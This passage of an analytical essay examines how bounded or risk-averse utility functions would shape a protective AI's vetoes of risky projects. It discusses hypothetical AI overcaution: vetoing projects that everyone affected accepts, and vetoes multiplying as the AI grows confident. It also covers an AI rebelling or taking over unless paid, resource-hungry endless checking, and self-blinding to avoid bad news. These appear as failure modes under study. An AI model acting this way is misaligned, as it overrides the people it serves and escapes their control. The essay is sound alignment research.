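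An AI that can only block projects could still act on this preference. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless engineers deflect it. The CARA AI would block the deflection, because the survivors' descendants might have a 10^−43 chance of ending up in the terrible future.

Aversion to risk can also lead to a similar conclusion. According to *Longtermism risk and extinction*, a forum post, a donor who is sufficiently averse to risk should fund organisations that work to hasten human extinction over ones that work to prevent it. The argument relies on a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and on the premise that a long and miserable future is worse than no future. The donor could instead fund work that makes a miserable future less likely, but a protective AI deciding on a single project may not have that option, since it can only allow or block the project.

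### Mitigating a catastrophe instead of preventing it

Forethought replies to both worries that a CARA agent cares almost as much about mitigating a catastrophe as about preventing it. Under CARA, a score of w gives a utility that falls short of 1 by e^(−αw). Adding x to the score multiplies this shortfall by e^(−αx), whatever the score was before. With α = 0.01 and x = 394, that factor is about 0.019. An outcome with 2,000 red paperclips and 394 blue ones is therefore about 98% less bad, in utility, than one with only the red paperclips, though most people would say the blue ones had hardly helped.

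The report tests this on the choice between rebellion and cooperation. The AI again has a 50% chance of succeeding if it rebels and a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates. There is now also an independent 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear. A successful rebellion would prevent all of them from appearing. If the AI cooperates and is paid, it can make 394 blue paperclips but cannot stop the red ones.

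The AI chooses cooperation even though cooperation leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe and rebellion leaves only a 10% chance. The 20% consists of a 9.8% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of a mitigated one. The mitigated catastrophe counts for so little that the difference between 10% and 9.8% decides the choice. The margin is narrow, since 394 is only just above the payment needed.

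In the general case, let R be the number of red paperclips. When R is large, catastrophes dominate the calculation, and the AI cooperates if

Pr(unmitigated | rebel) × e^(αR) > Pr(unmitigated | cooperate) × e^(αR) + Pr(mitigated | cooperate) × e^(αR − αx).

Dividing by e^(αR) and solving for x gives the payment that the AI needs:

x > (1/α) × ln[ Pr(mitigated | cooperate) / (Pr(unmitigated | rebel) − Pr(unmitigated | cooperate)) ].

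The expression no longer depends on the size of the catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe does not require a larger payment. But an *unmitigated* catastrophe must be less likely under cooperation than under rebellion. Otherwise, the expression has no solution and no payment is enough.

This reply is weakest for a very powerful AI. In the forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley calculates that a salary worth $800 gives the example AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 99.97%. A commenter objects that a stronger AI would reduce its risks most by taking over decisively. Forethought accepts that payment will not restrain AIs that are nearly certain of success, and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker ones. A protective AI that can block any dangerous project might well be too powerful for such a deal to restrain it.

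The same reasoning gives a limit on how much extra risk the AI will tolerate when it follows an instruction. Let m be the probability that the AI receives and spends its pay, given that a catastrophe occurs. Suppose that disobedience means no pay, and that obedience raises the probability of catastrophe from c₀ to c₁. If the payment is large enough to make mitigated catastrophes negligible, the AI obeys when c₁(1 − m) is less than c₀, or in other words when

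c₁/c₀ < 1/(1 − m).

With m at 50%, the AI will accept a doubling of the risk, and with m at 90%, it will accept a tenfold increase. For it to accept a thousandfold increase, m must be above 99.9%. Forethought, which gives these figures, concedes that this approach does not completely solve the problem, because some instructions could raise a very low risk by a factor of 1,000 or more.

Harder cases also require a larger payment. At $394, the mitigated catastrophes still have about 2% of their original weight, so the AI cannot tolerate more than about a fiftyfold increase, even if it is certain to be paid. Getting it to tolerate a thousandfold increase would take more than $690, which is still cheap.

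A more serious difficulty is that the limit depends only on the ratio between two risks, not on their absolute size. The AI would accept an instruction that raised the chance of catastrophe from one in a billion to one in a million only if m were above 99.9%, although the risk would still be small. With m at 90%, the same AI could accept an instruction that raised the chance from 5% to almost 50% in return for a few hundred dollars. The reply shows how to make such an AI obedient, but a protective AI is meant to notice that the second instruction is far more dangerous than the first.

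### An AI that has no pay or cares about welfare directly

If the AI receives no pay, m is zero and the limit on c₁/c₀ is 1. The AI then refuses any instruction that makes a sufficiently large catastrophe more likely, unless following the instruction brings a benefit that would survive the catastrophe.

Paying the AI does not necessarily help. Suppose people pay it the same wage whether it permits or vetoes a project, as they would pay a judge. It can then mitigate catastrophes equally well in either case, so both risks shrink by the same factor, and neither their ratio nor the verdict changes. The wage changes the verdict only if the AI loses it by issuing a veto, which would give the AI a reason to approve projects it believes are too dangerous.

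An AI that cares about human welfare directly could make a catastrophe less bad by doing some good in the near term, as Forethought suggests. Whether this is enough depends on α. In the running example, with α at 10^−10 per life, the AI would have to add about 39 billion good lives to make a catastrophe 98% less bad, and no plausible wage could pay for that. If the project's own million lives were safe from the catastrophe, they would make it only 0.01% less bad. The AI could then accept a relative increase of 0.01% in the risk of catastrophe. If that risk was already 1 in 1,000, permitting the project could add at most about 1 in 10 million.

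An α large enough for small good deeds to count as mitigation also makes the AI absurdly strict about some projects and absurdly lenient about others. At 0.01 per life, fewer than 400 additional good lives would make any catastrophe 98% less bad. The threshold for a project that might kill everyone and leave no benefits behind would then be about 10^−43,000,000. But if the project's million lives were safe from the catastrophe, the AI would let the chance of vast suffering rise from one in a million to near certainty to gain them.

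Forethought advises companies not to combine CARA with a goal such as unconstrained welfare maximisation. At the very least, respect for rules, laws and human instructions should constrain a risk-averse AI's concern for welfare. Forethought expects companies to impose such constraints anyway, since an AI that cared only about maximising welfare might abandon its assigned work for some charitable project even if it were risk-neutral. CARA is better suited to an AI whose goal is to follow instructions, because the worst outcomes for that AI are those in which it disobeys badly.

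That advice leaves out much of what people might want from a protective AI, which has to judge for itself whether a project threatens human welfare and may have to overrule the people proposing it. If it makes those judgments by maximising expected utility, its utility function needs a lower bound to keep remote possibilities of vast suffering from determining them.

The paperclip case shows the drawback of a lower bound. If we replace the CARA function with w/(K + |w|) and set K at 100 paperclips, a score of −2,000 has a utility of about −0.95. The AI now accepts the gamble for a large enough number of blue paperclips, which is what most people would want when the chance of the red paperclips is 1 in 100 million. But it would also accept the gamble if that chance were 50%. It would have little reason to mitigate the catastrophe either, because 394 blue paperclips would raise the utility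 of the catastrophe only from −0.95 to −0.94.

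## How the veto depends on welfare the AI cannot affect

A protective AI's utility function needs both an upper and a lower bound to keep remote chances of paradise or vast suffering from determining its decisions. But the bounded function applies to total welfare, which includes background welfare, the welfare that exists whatever the AI decides. Examples are the welfare of people who have already died and of any beings in galaxies too far away to reach. Background welfare cancels out under linear utility but not under bounded utility, where the value of one more life depends on how many lives there already are.

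### One project in an empty universe and a full one

As long as total welfare does not fall below zero, the example function u(w) = w/(K + |w|) gives a simple formula for the veto threshold:

p* = b/(b + L) × [1 − L/(K + w)].

The first factor is the linear threshold. The second is a correction between 0 and 1, and it is the only place where w appears.

Suppose that humanity has grown to 10^13 good lives, and that a project worth one million more would put all of them at risk. K is still ten billion. These figures are also invented, and the thresholds are calculated from them. The linear threshold is about 10^−7. If no welfare exists outside this civilisation, w and L are both 10^13, the correction is about 1/1,000, and the AI vetoes the project when the risk is above about 10^−10. If another 10^16 good lives exist where the AI cannot affect them, the correction is 0.999 and the threshold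 is about 10^−7, so the AI accepts a thousand times as much risk to the same people for the same benefit.

| Background welfare, in good lives | Veto threshold p* |
|---|---|
| −10^16 | 10^−7 |
| −10^13 | 10^−4 |
| 0 | 10^−10 |
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^−8 |
| 10^16 | 10^−7 |

The thousandfold change comes from the shape of the curve. In the empty universe, the catastrophe takes utility from 0.999 to zero, and the last 1% of the deaths account for about 91% of that drop, because the curve is steep only near zero. The project adds its million lives where the curve is almost flat. With 10^16 good lives in the background, the catastrophe lowers total welfare by only a tenth of a per cent, so welfare stays far from the steep part. Over so short a stretch the curve is nearly straight, and a life lost therefore counts almost exactly as much as a life gained. Both count for extremely little, but the veto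 depends only on their ratio.

The result is stranger in the row for −10^13, where distant galaxies contain as much suffering as this civilisation contains good. Total welfare is then zero, so the project's benefit falls on the steepest part of the curve, and the AI will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the whole civilisation. That is a million times the risk it would accept if those galaxies were empty.

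A large background can also make the AI stricter. In the standing example, with ten billion people and nothing else, the threshold for a loss of 10^15 lives is about 1.7 × 10^−5. If there are also 10^16 good lives that the AI cannot affect, the threshold falls to 9 × 10^−10, close to the linear threshold of 10^−9. The floor no longer limits how much the loss counts, because total welfare stays far above it. The probability below which no loss can justify a veto still exists, but it falls from about 1 in 60,000 to 5 × 10^−17. A very large background therefore makes the AI treat every loss that is small beside it almost linearly, which restores much of the strictness that the bound was supposed to remove.

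### Why a different bounded function would not help

No function with both a ceiling and a floor is independent of background welfare. To see why, suppose that adding a constant c to every outcome never changes the AI's ranking of its options. Then u(w) and u(w + c), treated as two utility functions, rank every gamble in the same way. It is a standard result of expected utility theory that two such functions can differ only in their zero point and their unit, so

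u(w + c) = A(c)u(w) + B(c),

where A(c) is positive. Now raise welfare in steps of size c and compare the utility gained on each step with the utility gained on the one before. B(c) cancels, which leaves

u(w + 2c) − u(w + c) = A(c)[u(w + c) − u(w)].

Every step is therefore worth A(c) times the step below it. If A(c) is 1, all the steps are equal, and utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor. If A(c) is greater than 1, the steps grow on the way up, so there is no ceiling. If A(c) is less than 1, they grow on the way down, so there is no floor.

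The equation also fixes the form of the function. Raising welfare by c and then by d multiplies the size of a step in utility by A(c)A(d), which must equal A(c + d). For an increasing utility function, this makes A exponential, so u must be linear or exponential, up to a choice of zero point and unit. John Pratt's 1964 paper *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* described this family. CARA is the exponential member with a ceiling, and an AI that uses it vetoes almost anything that carries a remote chance of vast suffering. The mirror image of CARA, e^(αw), has a floor and no ceiling.

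So the designers of a protective AI have to accept that its veto depends partly on welfare it cannot affect, give up one of the bounds, or apply the bounded function to something other than total welfare.

### The Egyptology objection

Many philosophers think it is absurd for the value of a choice to depend on welfare that the choice cannot affect. Their usual example comes from population ethics. If the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, then whether it is good to have a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and research on ancient Egypt would be relevant to the decision.

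Wilkinson turns this into an objection to theories of risk. His principle of Background Independence holds that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two gambles never changes which is better. Anyone who denies it must accept that the choice between two gambles can depend on events in ancient Egypt that neither gamble affects. The bounded AI's veto depends on unaffected welfare in the same way. If the project above has a 10^−8 chance of destroying the civilisation, the AI should veto it in an otherwise empty universe and permit it in one with 10^16 other good lives. The AI would therefore have a reason to fund archaeology and telescopes before deciding, to learn how many other good lives there are.

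Beckstead and Thomas give a version of the objection that applies to every timid theory, whether or not it uses expected utility. It has two premises:

1. A much higher chance of creating many more good lives is better than a much lower chance of creating fewer.
2. This is still true whatever may be happening in galaxies that nobody can affect.

Suppose there is a probability p that n good lives exist in another galaxy. One option would create n lives here with a much smaller probability q, and only if the other galaxy is empty. The other would create N lives here, a trillion times as many, exactly when the other galaxy is inhabited, which has probability p. The premises imply that the second option is better. Counting the lives in both galaxies, the first option gives n lives with probability p + q, and the second gives n + N lives with probability p. A timid theory must sometimes hold that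 no increase in the payoff can make up for such a slight fall in probability, so in some case of this kind it will not rank the second option higher. Since the first premise is very hard to deny, the timid theory has to deny the second.

The example function gives the same kind of result for losses. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a distant galaxy contains 10^14 lives of suffering, and that the AI can permit only one of two projects with equal benefits. The first project has a one in a million chance of causing a loss of 10^14 lives, and can cause it only if the galaxy is free of suffering. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 10^20 lives, and causes it exactly when the galaxy contains the suffering.

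The AI prefers the second project, although it is a thousand times as likely to cause a loss and the loss would be a million times as large. In the cases where that loss would occur, suffering far away has already lowered utility to −0.9999, so the second project lowers expected utility by only 10^−7, while the first lowers it by 1.5 × 10^−6.

Distance makes such cases vivid, but Beckstead and Thomas think it is just as strange for a decision to depend so heavily on unaffected people nearby. They also point out that if we could greatly improve hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty, nobody could plausibly call this trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

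### How much dependence is acceptable

One reply is that nearly everyone has to accept some dependence. Russell considers Separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two local ones never changes which is better, even if the distant prospect is uncertain. If only the number of good lives matters, Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, which says that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level.

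The proof uses a lottery W, the coin-tossing game that also causes trouble for fanatics, in which the prize is 2^n good lives if the first heads comes on toss n. Two other lotteries, X and Y, have the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in every prize, so W is better than either. Separability then implies that W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy must together be better than X here and Y there.

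But the prizes of X and Y can depend on one extra coin. On heads, X gives one life and Y gives one life less than twice W's prize, and on tails they swap. Together, X and Y then always give exactly as much as two copies of W, so two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

Russell concludes that we should not trust strong intuitions about Separability. This reply gives the bounded AI limited help, because Separability contradicts stochastic dominance only when prospects can have infinitely many outcomes. A version of Separability restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance and is enough for the argument against timidity. Russell leaves open whether this restricted version is true, but doubts that anything supports it without also supporting the full one. Beckstead and Thomas had already allowed that modest violations of Separability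 might be acceptable and objected only to dramatic ones, and a veto threshold that varies by a factor of a million is not a modest violation.

Some of the dependence can also be defended directly. Many people would want more caution over the only civilisation in existence than over one of a thousand, and the example function gives this result, with thresholds of 10^−10 and 10^−7 respectively. This defence does not cover the row for −10^13, where suffering far away makes the AI careless with the good lives it could protect.

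The bounded AI does escape another of Wilkinson's arguments, the Indology objection. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism, accepts Background Independence, and is very uncertain about how much welfare there was in the ancient Indus Valley. With the right kind of uncertainty, stochastic dominance requires this person to prefer a risky gamble to a safe one. Yet they know that if they learned the exact amount of welfare through research, they would no longer prefer the risky gamble, whatever the amount was.

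The step from an uncertain background to each possible constant relies on Background Independence, so it fails for someone who maximises, for example, the expected arctangent of total welfare, which is bounded above and below. Under uncertainty, that person's expected utility for each gamble is an average over the possible backgrounds. If the risky gamble has the higher average, it must have the higher expected utility for at least one background, and research might show that this background is the true one. The research is then worth doing, and its result cannot be known in advance. However, this person still faces the original Egyptology objection, which Wilkinson considers more severe for those who reject Background Independence than for those who accept it.

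### Vetoing a risk that everyone would accept

Because the veto depends on welfare the AI cannot affect, the AI can also block a project that everyone it protects would accept. Suppose the project in the standing example would make each of the ten billion lives 0.01% better, and its catastrophe would kill everyone. If each person wants the highest expected welfare and would lose the whole value of their life by dying, each will accept a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000. The bounded AI vetoes the project at any risk above 1 in 20,000. If the risk is 1 in 15,000, the veto therefore lowers everyone's expected welfare.

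In her doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) proves that this kind of conflict is unavoidable if we combine a bounded utility function with an additive axiology, on which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains. The combination violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

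People might be cautious about their own lives too, and refuse the same risks as the AI. Kosonen answers this objection with a case in which Alice has two options. The safe one leaves her welfare as it is, and the risky one gives her an even chance of gaining or losing welfare, with the possible gain slightly larger than the possible loss. Alice is averse to risk, but the possible gain is large enough for her to prefer the risky option. If she were the only person in the world, the bounded theory would also rank it higher.

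The result changes if there are also many other people who, whatever Alice chooses, will have very good lives if her gamble would succeed and neutral lives if it would fail. If she would win, their good lives already bring utility close to its upper bound, so her gain adds almost nothing, but if she would lose, utility is not near the bound and her loss counts in full. The theory then favours the safe option, even though it is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else.

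A veto can have the same structure. Suppose the ten billion people are as cautious as the AI would be if nobody else existed, and accept only risks below 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that an unknown fact of physics determines both whether the project is safe and whether distant galaxies are habitable. If the project is safe, those galaxies contain 10^13 good lives, and if it is dangerous, they contain none. The veto threshold then falls to about 2 × 10^−10. The AI would block the project over a one in a million risk that every affected person accepts, because there might be people in distant galaxies, even though the project changes nothing for them.

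Suppose Alice can take an even chance of gaining or losing a fixed amount of welfare. Whether she wants to take it or decline, there is some number of unaffected strangers at which an AI following a theory with both upper and lower bounds on utility would overrule her. If a theory ranked the gamble at least as high as declining at every level of background welfare, each further rise in welfare of that size would have to add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility would have no upper bound. If it ranked declining at least as high as the gamble at every level, each further fall would have to remove at least as much utility as the one before, so utility would have no lower bound. A theory with both bounds must therefore rank the gamble below declining at some levels of background welfare and above it at others.

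The result is related to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individual and overall betterness both follow expected utility theory, and Ex Ante Pareto holds, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. A bounded function of total welfare is not such a sum.

Ex Ante Pareto is arguably too strong for catastrophes, because each person considers only their own chance of dying, while a protective AI has good reason to care that everyone would die at once. This is a reasonable reply in the first case, where the project endangers all ten billion people, but it does not justify overruling Alice, whose choice does not affect the others. As Kosonen points out, theories that ignore very small probabilities also violate Ex Ante Pareto, so the violation is not a reason to prefer them to a bounded utility function.

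### Bounding only part of the total

Pratt's result applies to a function of total welfare, so the designers could try to avoid it by bounding something else. Russell describes a model with one bounded utility function for nearby welfare and another for distant welfare, where options are ranked by the expected sum of the two. In this model, Fanaticism is false and Separability is true. If the example function applied only to the region the AI could affect, the threshold for the civilisation of 10^13 lives would be 10^−10 regardless of what existed elsewhere.

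The model gives each region its own ceiling, so good lives no longer count equally wherever they are. Once a distant galaxy is close to its ceiling, no number of extra good lives there can make up for a large loss here. Someone would also have to draw the border between regions, and every threshold could change if a spacecraft crossed it. Within a region, the veto would still depend on welfare the AI cannot affect, because most people there will have nothing to do with any given project.

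A more radical repair is to apply the bounded function only to the difference the AI makes. A veto then makes a difference of zero, and permission a difference of +b or −L. With the example function, the threshold for the civilisation of 10^13 lives becomes about 1 in 10,000, and welfare in ancient Egypt or distant galaxies no longer affects it.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) examines people who think about doing good in this way. The paper defines the difference an agent makes as how much better the outcome is than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Its objections are to risk aversion about that difference rather than to bounded utility itself, but Beckstead and Thomas say the objections apply to all timid views.

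The meaning of "doing nothing" is unclear for a protective AI. Suppose the AI has already averted a disaster that would have killed all 10^13 people, and that a new project would put them at risk again. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, the AI counts the 10^13 lives it has already saved, and its threshold for the new project is 10^−10, compared with 10^−4 if the baseline resets with every project. Under the first baseline, the AI's past successes act as a new kind of background welfare. An AI could avoid a fixed baseline by comparing its options two at a time, but Greaves and colleagues note that risk aversion about the difference between options would then lead to cycles, with no option ranked highest.

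If the baseline does start afresh, the verdict depends on how people divide up their proposals. Suppose that a thousand projects would each add a million good lives, that each endangers a different colony of ten billion people, and that there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that would make them all fail. If the AI judges the projects separately, the threshold for each is about 1 in 5,000, so it vetoes them all. If the developers submit them together, the benefits add up almost in full while the bound limits the combined loss, so the threshold rises to about 8% and the AI approves the package. With linear utility, the threshold is 1 in 10,000 either way. Wilkinson mentions a similar complaint against some other decision theories, which can evaluate two gambles differently together than separately, and finds it unclear which evaluation such a theory should follow.

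The repair also conflicts with stochastic dominance. Greaves and colleagues use an example with one coin toss, given here in billions of good lives.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and option B gives an even chance of 10 or 20 + x. B is therefore better for anyone who cares about how good the world is. But compared with doing nothing, A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B makes no difference on heads and a difference of 20 + x on tails. An agent that is risk-averse about the difference it makes will choose A if x is small enough.

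With a bounded utility function, the AI can choose A however large x is. If K is ten billion, A's difference has a utility of exactly 0.5. B has an even chance of a utility of zero and an even chance of a utility below 1, so its expected utility is always below 0.5. The AI would therefore turn down an even chance of any finite number of extra lives, even though B has no disadvantage for the world that would offset them.

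Several agents that reason like this can defeat their own purpose. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose between saving two lives for certain while causing some small harm, and taking an even chance of saving four lives or none. The two gambles are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both agents gamble, they save four lives for certain. If both are averse enough to risk in their own contribution, they both take the safe option, which also saves four lives but causes the small harm twice. Two copies of a protective AI, each judging only its own effects, could do the same.

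Greaves and colleagues claim that such preferences cannot express pure benevolence, which is a concern for how good the world is, though they do not claim that the preferences are always wrong. Their objection matters for a protective AI because that concern is the reason for building one.

### Uncertainty about the background

In practice the AI would not know how much welfare exists beyond its reach, and small doubts about this can greatly change the threshold. In the earlier example of a civilisation of 10^13 lives, suppose the AI is almost certain that there are 10^16 other good lives, but sees a one in a million chance that there are none. The threshold is then about 2 × 10^−10, whereas it would be about 10^−7 if the AI were certain that the other lives existed. The unlikely case has most of the influence on the threshold because extinction in an otherwise empty universe lowers utility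 by about a billion times as much as the same deaths in one with the other 10^16 lives. The chance of an otherwise empty universe would have to fall to about one in a billion before the threshold reached half of 10^−7.

Beckstead and Thomas describe the same effect in a story about a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Under a bounded theory, a policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, may be better than one that would almost certainly help everyone alive. If the past was as good as it seems, utility is already so close to its ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing.

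If the AI is uncertain enough about background welfare, the extreme vetoes that the bound was meant to prevent can return. Wilkinson draws here on the philosopher Christian Tarsney's work on stochastic dominance under background uncertainty. Suppose the AI's beliefs about background welfare follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If the curve is wide enough, a small chance of a sufficiently large prize stochastically dominates a smaller certain prize, even though neither dominates the other when the background is known. By symmetry, a certain small loss dominates a small chance of a sufficiently large one.

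A project might be worth a million lives and carry a 10^−18 chance of catastrophe. If the AI thinks the true background welfare is as likely as not to be more than 10^24 lives away from its central estimate, then there is some finite loss for which vetoing the project dominates allowing it. An expected-utility maximiser must then veto the project whatever increasing utility function it has, bounded or not. Wilkinson concedes that people may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out a distribution like this, but an AI would know far less about the rest of the universe.

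## What the AI does when welfare is close to a bound

Doubts about distant galaxies are one way for extreme vetoes to return. Good news about humanity's own future is another. Suppose the AI is certain that humanity will go on to have 10^30 good lives, and that a project would add a million more but carry some risk of extinction, which would take total welfare to zero. K is still ten billion. (These figures are invented too, and everything calculated from them is arithmetic on the example.)

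Utility in this future is 1 − 10^−20. The project's million extra lives would raise it by 10^−44, while extinction would lower it by almost exactly 1, so the AI vetoes the project if it carries an extinction risk above 10^−44. Under linear utility the threshold is 10^−24, so the bound makes the AI stricter by a factor of 10^20.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that only trivial improvements are possible close to an upper bound, so a better project would hardly help. The distance left to the bound is 10^−20, so no benefit, however large, could justify a risk of extinction above about 10^−20, which is an extreme form of timidity about gains.

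The extra strictness applies only to losses that are nearly total. If the project put half of the future at risk instead of all of it, the threshold would be about 10^−24, half the linear one. Extinction is twice as bad as losing half the future for the linear AI, but 10^20 times as bad for the bounded AI. This is because 5 × 10^29 good lives are already so close to the bound that doubling their number adds almost nothing.

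### How doubt about the future changes the threshold

No AI could be certain of 10^30 good lives. Suppose instead that this future has a probability of q, and that the world otherwise stays at ten billion. The project adds its million lives in either case, and the catastrophe would kill everyone in either case. Unless q is almost exactly 1, nearly all of the project's expected benefit comes from the small future, where the curve is still steep. The threshold is then approximately

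p* ≈ (1 − q) × 0.000025 / [q + (1 − q) × 0.5].

| Probability q of the great future | p* with u(w) = w/(K + \|w\|) | p* with linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^−5 | 10^−4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 × 10^−5 | 2 × 10^−24 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 × 10^−7 | 10^−24 |
| 0.999999 | 2.5 × 10^−11 | 10^−24 |
| 1 | 10^−44 | 10^−24 |

At even odds, the great future divides the bounded AI's threshold by only three, compared with about 5 × 10^19 for the linear AI. The bounded AI stays more lenient than the linear one until its doubt about the great future falls below about 4 × 10^−20. No evidence could justify that much confidence, so a sensible AI would never reach the limiting threshold of 10^−44.

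The threshold becomes a nuisance much sooner, though. Once q is high, dividing the AI's doubt by ten also divides the threshold by ten. An AI that is 99.9999% sure of the great future vetoes the project if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 40 billion, and hardly any large project could be shown to be safer than that.

A real chance that humanity will survive and stay fairly small keeps the AI from being overcautious. Two other kinds of doubt do not. If the AI gives even odds to a future with 10^30 good lives and one with 10^20, the threshold is 5 × 10^−25, because both futures are far out on the flat part of the curve. If the alternative to the great future is an extinction that would happen anyway and wipe out the project's benefit, the threshold goes back to 10^−44.

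Confidence in a good future therefore makes a protective AI overcautious, and each disaster it averts gives it good reason to become more confident. It could reasonably raise q each time and then block projects that it would have allowed the year before. Unless its designers move the bound as civilisation grows, they should expect the number of vetoes to rise with the AI's success. They should also expect opponents of a project to tell the AI that the future will be very good without the project.

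### Giving up a vast population for a small, safe one

The same flattening affects choices between populations of very different sizes. A comment in an online discussion of bounded utility uses the function 1 − 1/n², which also has a ceiling of 1, where n is the number of people living good lives. The formula is undefined when n is zero, so the comment gives extinction a utility of zero. Ten people who are certain to survive have a utility of 0.99. A 90% chance of a population too large to write down, with a 10% chance that nobody survives, has an expected utility of about 0.9. An AI with this function would prefer the ten people to the gamble, and would even prefer four people who are certain to survive, whose utility is 0.9375.

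How bad this looks depends on how many people exist at the start. If there are only ten, the AI vetoes a plan that would multiply their numbers at a 10% risk of extinction, and many people would agree with the veto. But if the immense population already exists and faces a 10% risk of extinction that the AI can remove only by killing all but ten people, the AI does so. The final numbers and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the number of good lives cannot treat the cases differently.

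The comment's author suspects that other functions would have the same problem to some extent, and the example function does. It flattens much later than 1 − 1/n², so the AI would need at least 90 billion certain survivors before it gave up a 90% chance of 10^30 good lives, but 90 billion is still only about one in 10^19 of those lives.

An AI that can only block projects could not carry out the killing, but its veto could have the same result. Suppose a civilisation of 10^30 good lives depends on a power source that is about to fail. Engineers can replace it, with a 10% chance of an accident that kills everyone. If they don't, all but 100 billion people will die. Allowing the replacement has an expected utility of 0.9, and vetoing it has a utility of about 0.909, so the AI vetoes it. The linear AI would allow it, as would most people.

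The linear AI does worse in the opposite case. If the civilisation had 100 billion people and wanted to grow to 10^30, the linear AI would let it accept a 99.9999% chance of extinction for a one-in-a-million chance of success. The bounded AI would refuse any risk of extinction above about 9%. But if an AI ranks options only by expected utility, the curvature that makes it refuse the reckless expansion also makes it forbid the repair.

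### An agent that is never quite satisfied

So far the AI has only judged projects that people bring to it. When welfare is close to its upper bound, the AI also has a reason to act on its own. It can hardly improve on the good outcome it expects, but it can always try to make that outcome more certain.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. This goal is less safe than it looks. The AI has no use for extra paperclips, but it can never be completely sure that it has finished. It might have miscounted, or its memories of making the paperclips might be false. Continuing to check therefore always has a slightly higher expected utility than stopping, and more computers and raw material allow better checks.

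Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already described this process for an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, the AI runs a batch of tests to check that they meet the specification, then a second batch, then a third. Each batch is worth much less than the one before, but the AI keeps testing, and acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter of *Superintelligence* on this kind of failure, uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for cases in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense.

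Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses the example of a machine that collects stamps. If its utility stops rising at a certain number of stamps, the machine still maximises the probability of having that many, and it may take extreme measures to raise that probability by an infinitesimal amount.

Bostrom's condition about other actions is the important one. People check a locked door once or twice and then leave, because they have other things to do. An AI that cares about human welfare could help people instead of checking again, but the closer welfare is to the bound, the less that help adds to the AI's utility.

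In the present world of ten billion good lives, removing a one in a billion chance of extinction is worth about 20 good lives to the bounded AI, compared with 10 to the linear one. The bounded AI would therefore reject an inspection that removed this risk but sacrificed more than about 20 good lives. If it were otherwise certain of 10^30 good lives, it would let the future shrink to a little over 10^19, about one in every 100 billion, to remove the same risk.

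A protective AI would often check by delaying. It could block a project until another review was complete, and then ask for a review of that review. With welfare close to the bound, the AI would accept the delay even if it meant losing all of the project's million lives, as long as the review lowered the risk of extinction by more than 10^−44.

### Capping the expectation instead

One possible remedy is to let the AI stop when its expected utility is high enough. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes such an agent, a satisficer, with utility linear in paperclips and a target of nine. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, it has reached the target and has no reason to make more or recount them.

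The satisficer caps the expected number of paperclips, whereas an agent with a bounded utility function caps what each outcome can contribute and then takes the expectation. A commenter on the post illustrates the difference with a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the satisficer is content with this gamble, although it will almost certainly produce no paperclips. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would much rather have nine for certain.

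Giving the AI both the example function and a target for its expected utility would remove both the fanaticism and the endless checking. But the AI would then have no preference between options that both reach the target. In the standing example, with a target of 0.49, permission and a veto both reach the target until the chance of extinction is about 2%, and a protective AI should not be indifferent between a veto and a risk that large of killing everyone.

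Armstrong worries that a satisficer may find it easiest to reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. One commenter gives the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, who goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips, and if she wins, she can take nine or hold out for ten. Sally knows that, as a satisficer, she would take the nine, so her expected prize is 8.5, below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten, which raises the expected prize to nine, so Sally does better by becoming a maximiser before the toss. Requiring the AI to keep its expected utility above the target from then on would make matters worse, because a protective AI could then stop looking for catastrophes once it had reached the target. As another comment notes, an AI under this requirement could blind itself or switch itself off so that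 no bad news could reach it.

### When a bounded agent would leave people alone

The usual reply to the argument about endless checking is that a bounded agent has little to gain from a risky grand plan. A stamp collector with unbounded utility might accept a 1% chance of taking over the world because success would bring it a planet's worth of stamps. A bounded collector that already has its stamps, with only a one in a billion chance of being wrong about this, can gain at most 10^−9 by taking over. If a failed attempt would cost it the stamps, the plan must have a better than 99.9999999% chance of success, so even a 99.9% chance is far too low. The collector would do better to recount its stamps at home, or to make modest requests that nobody has a reason to resist.

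Greater intelligence would not necessarily make this agent more dangerous. The agent might find a more reliable plan for a takeover, but it might also become more certain of its stamps and so have even less to gain from a takeover.

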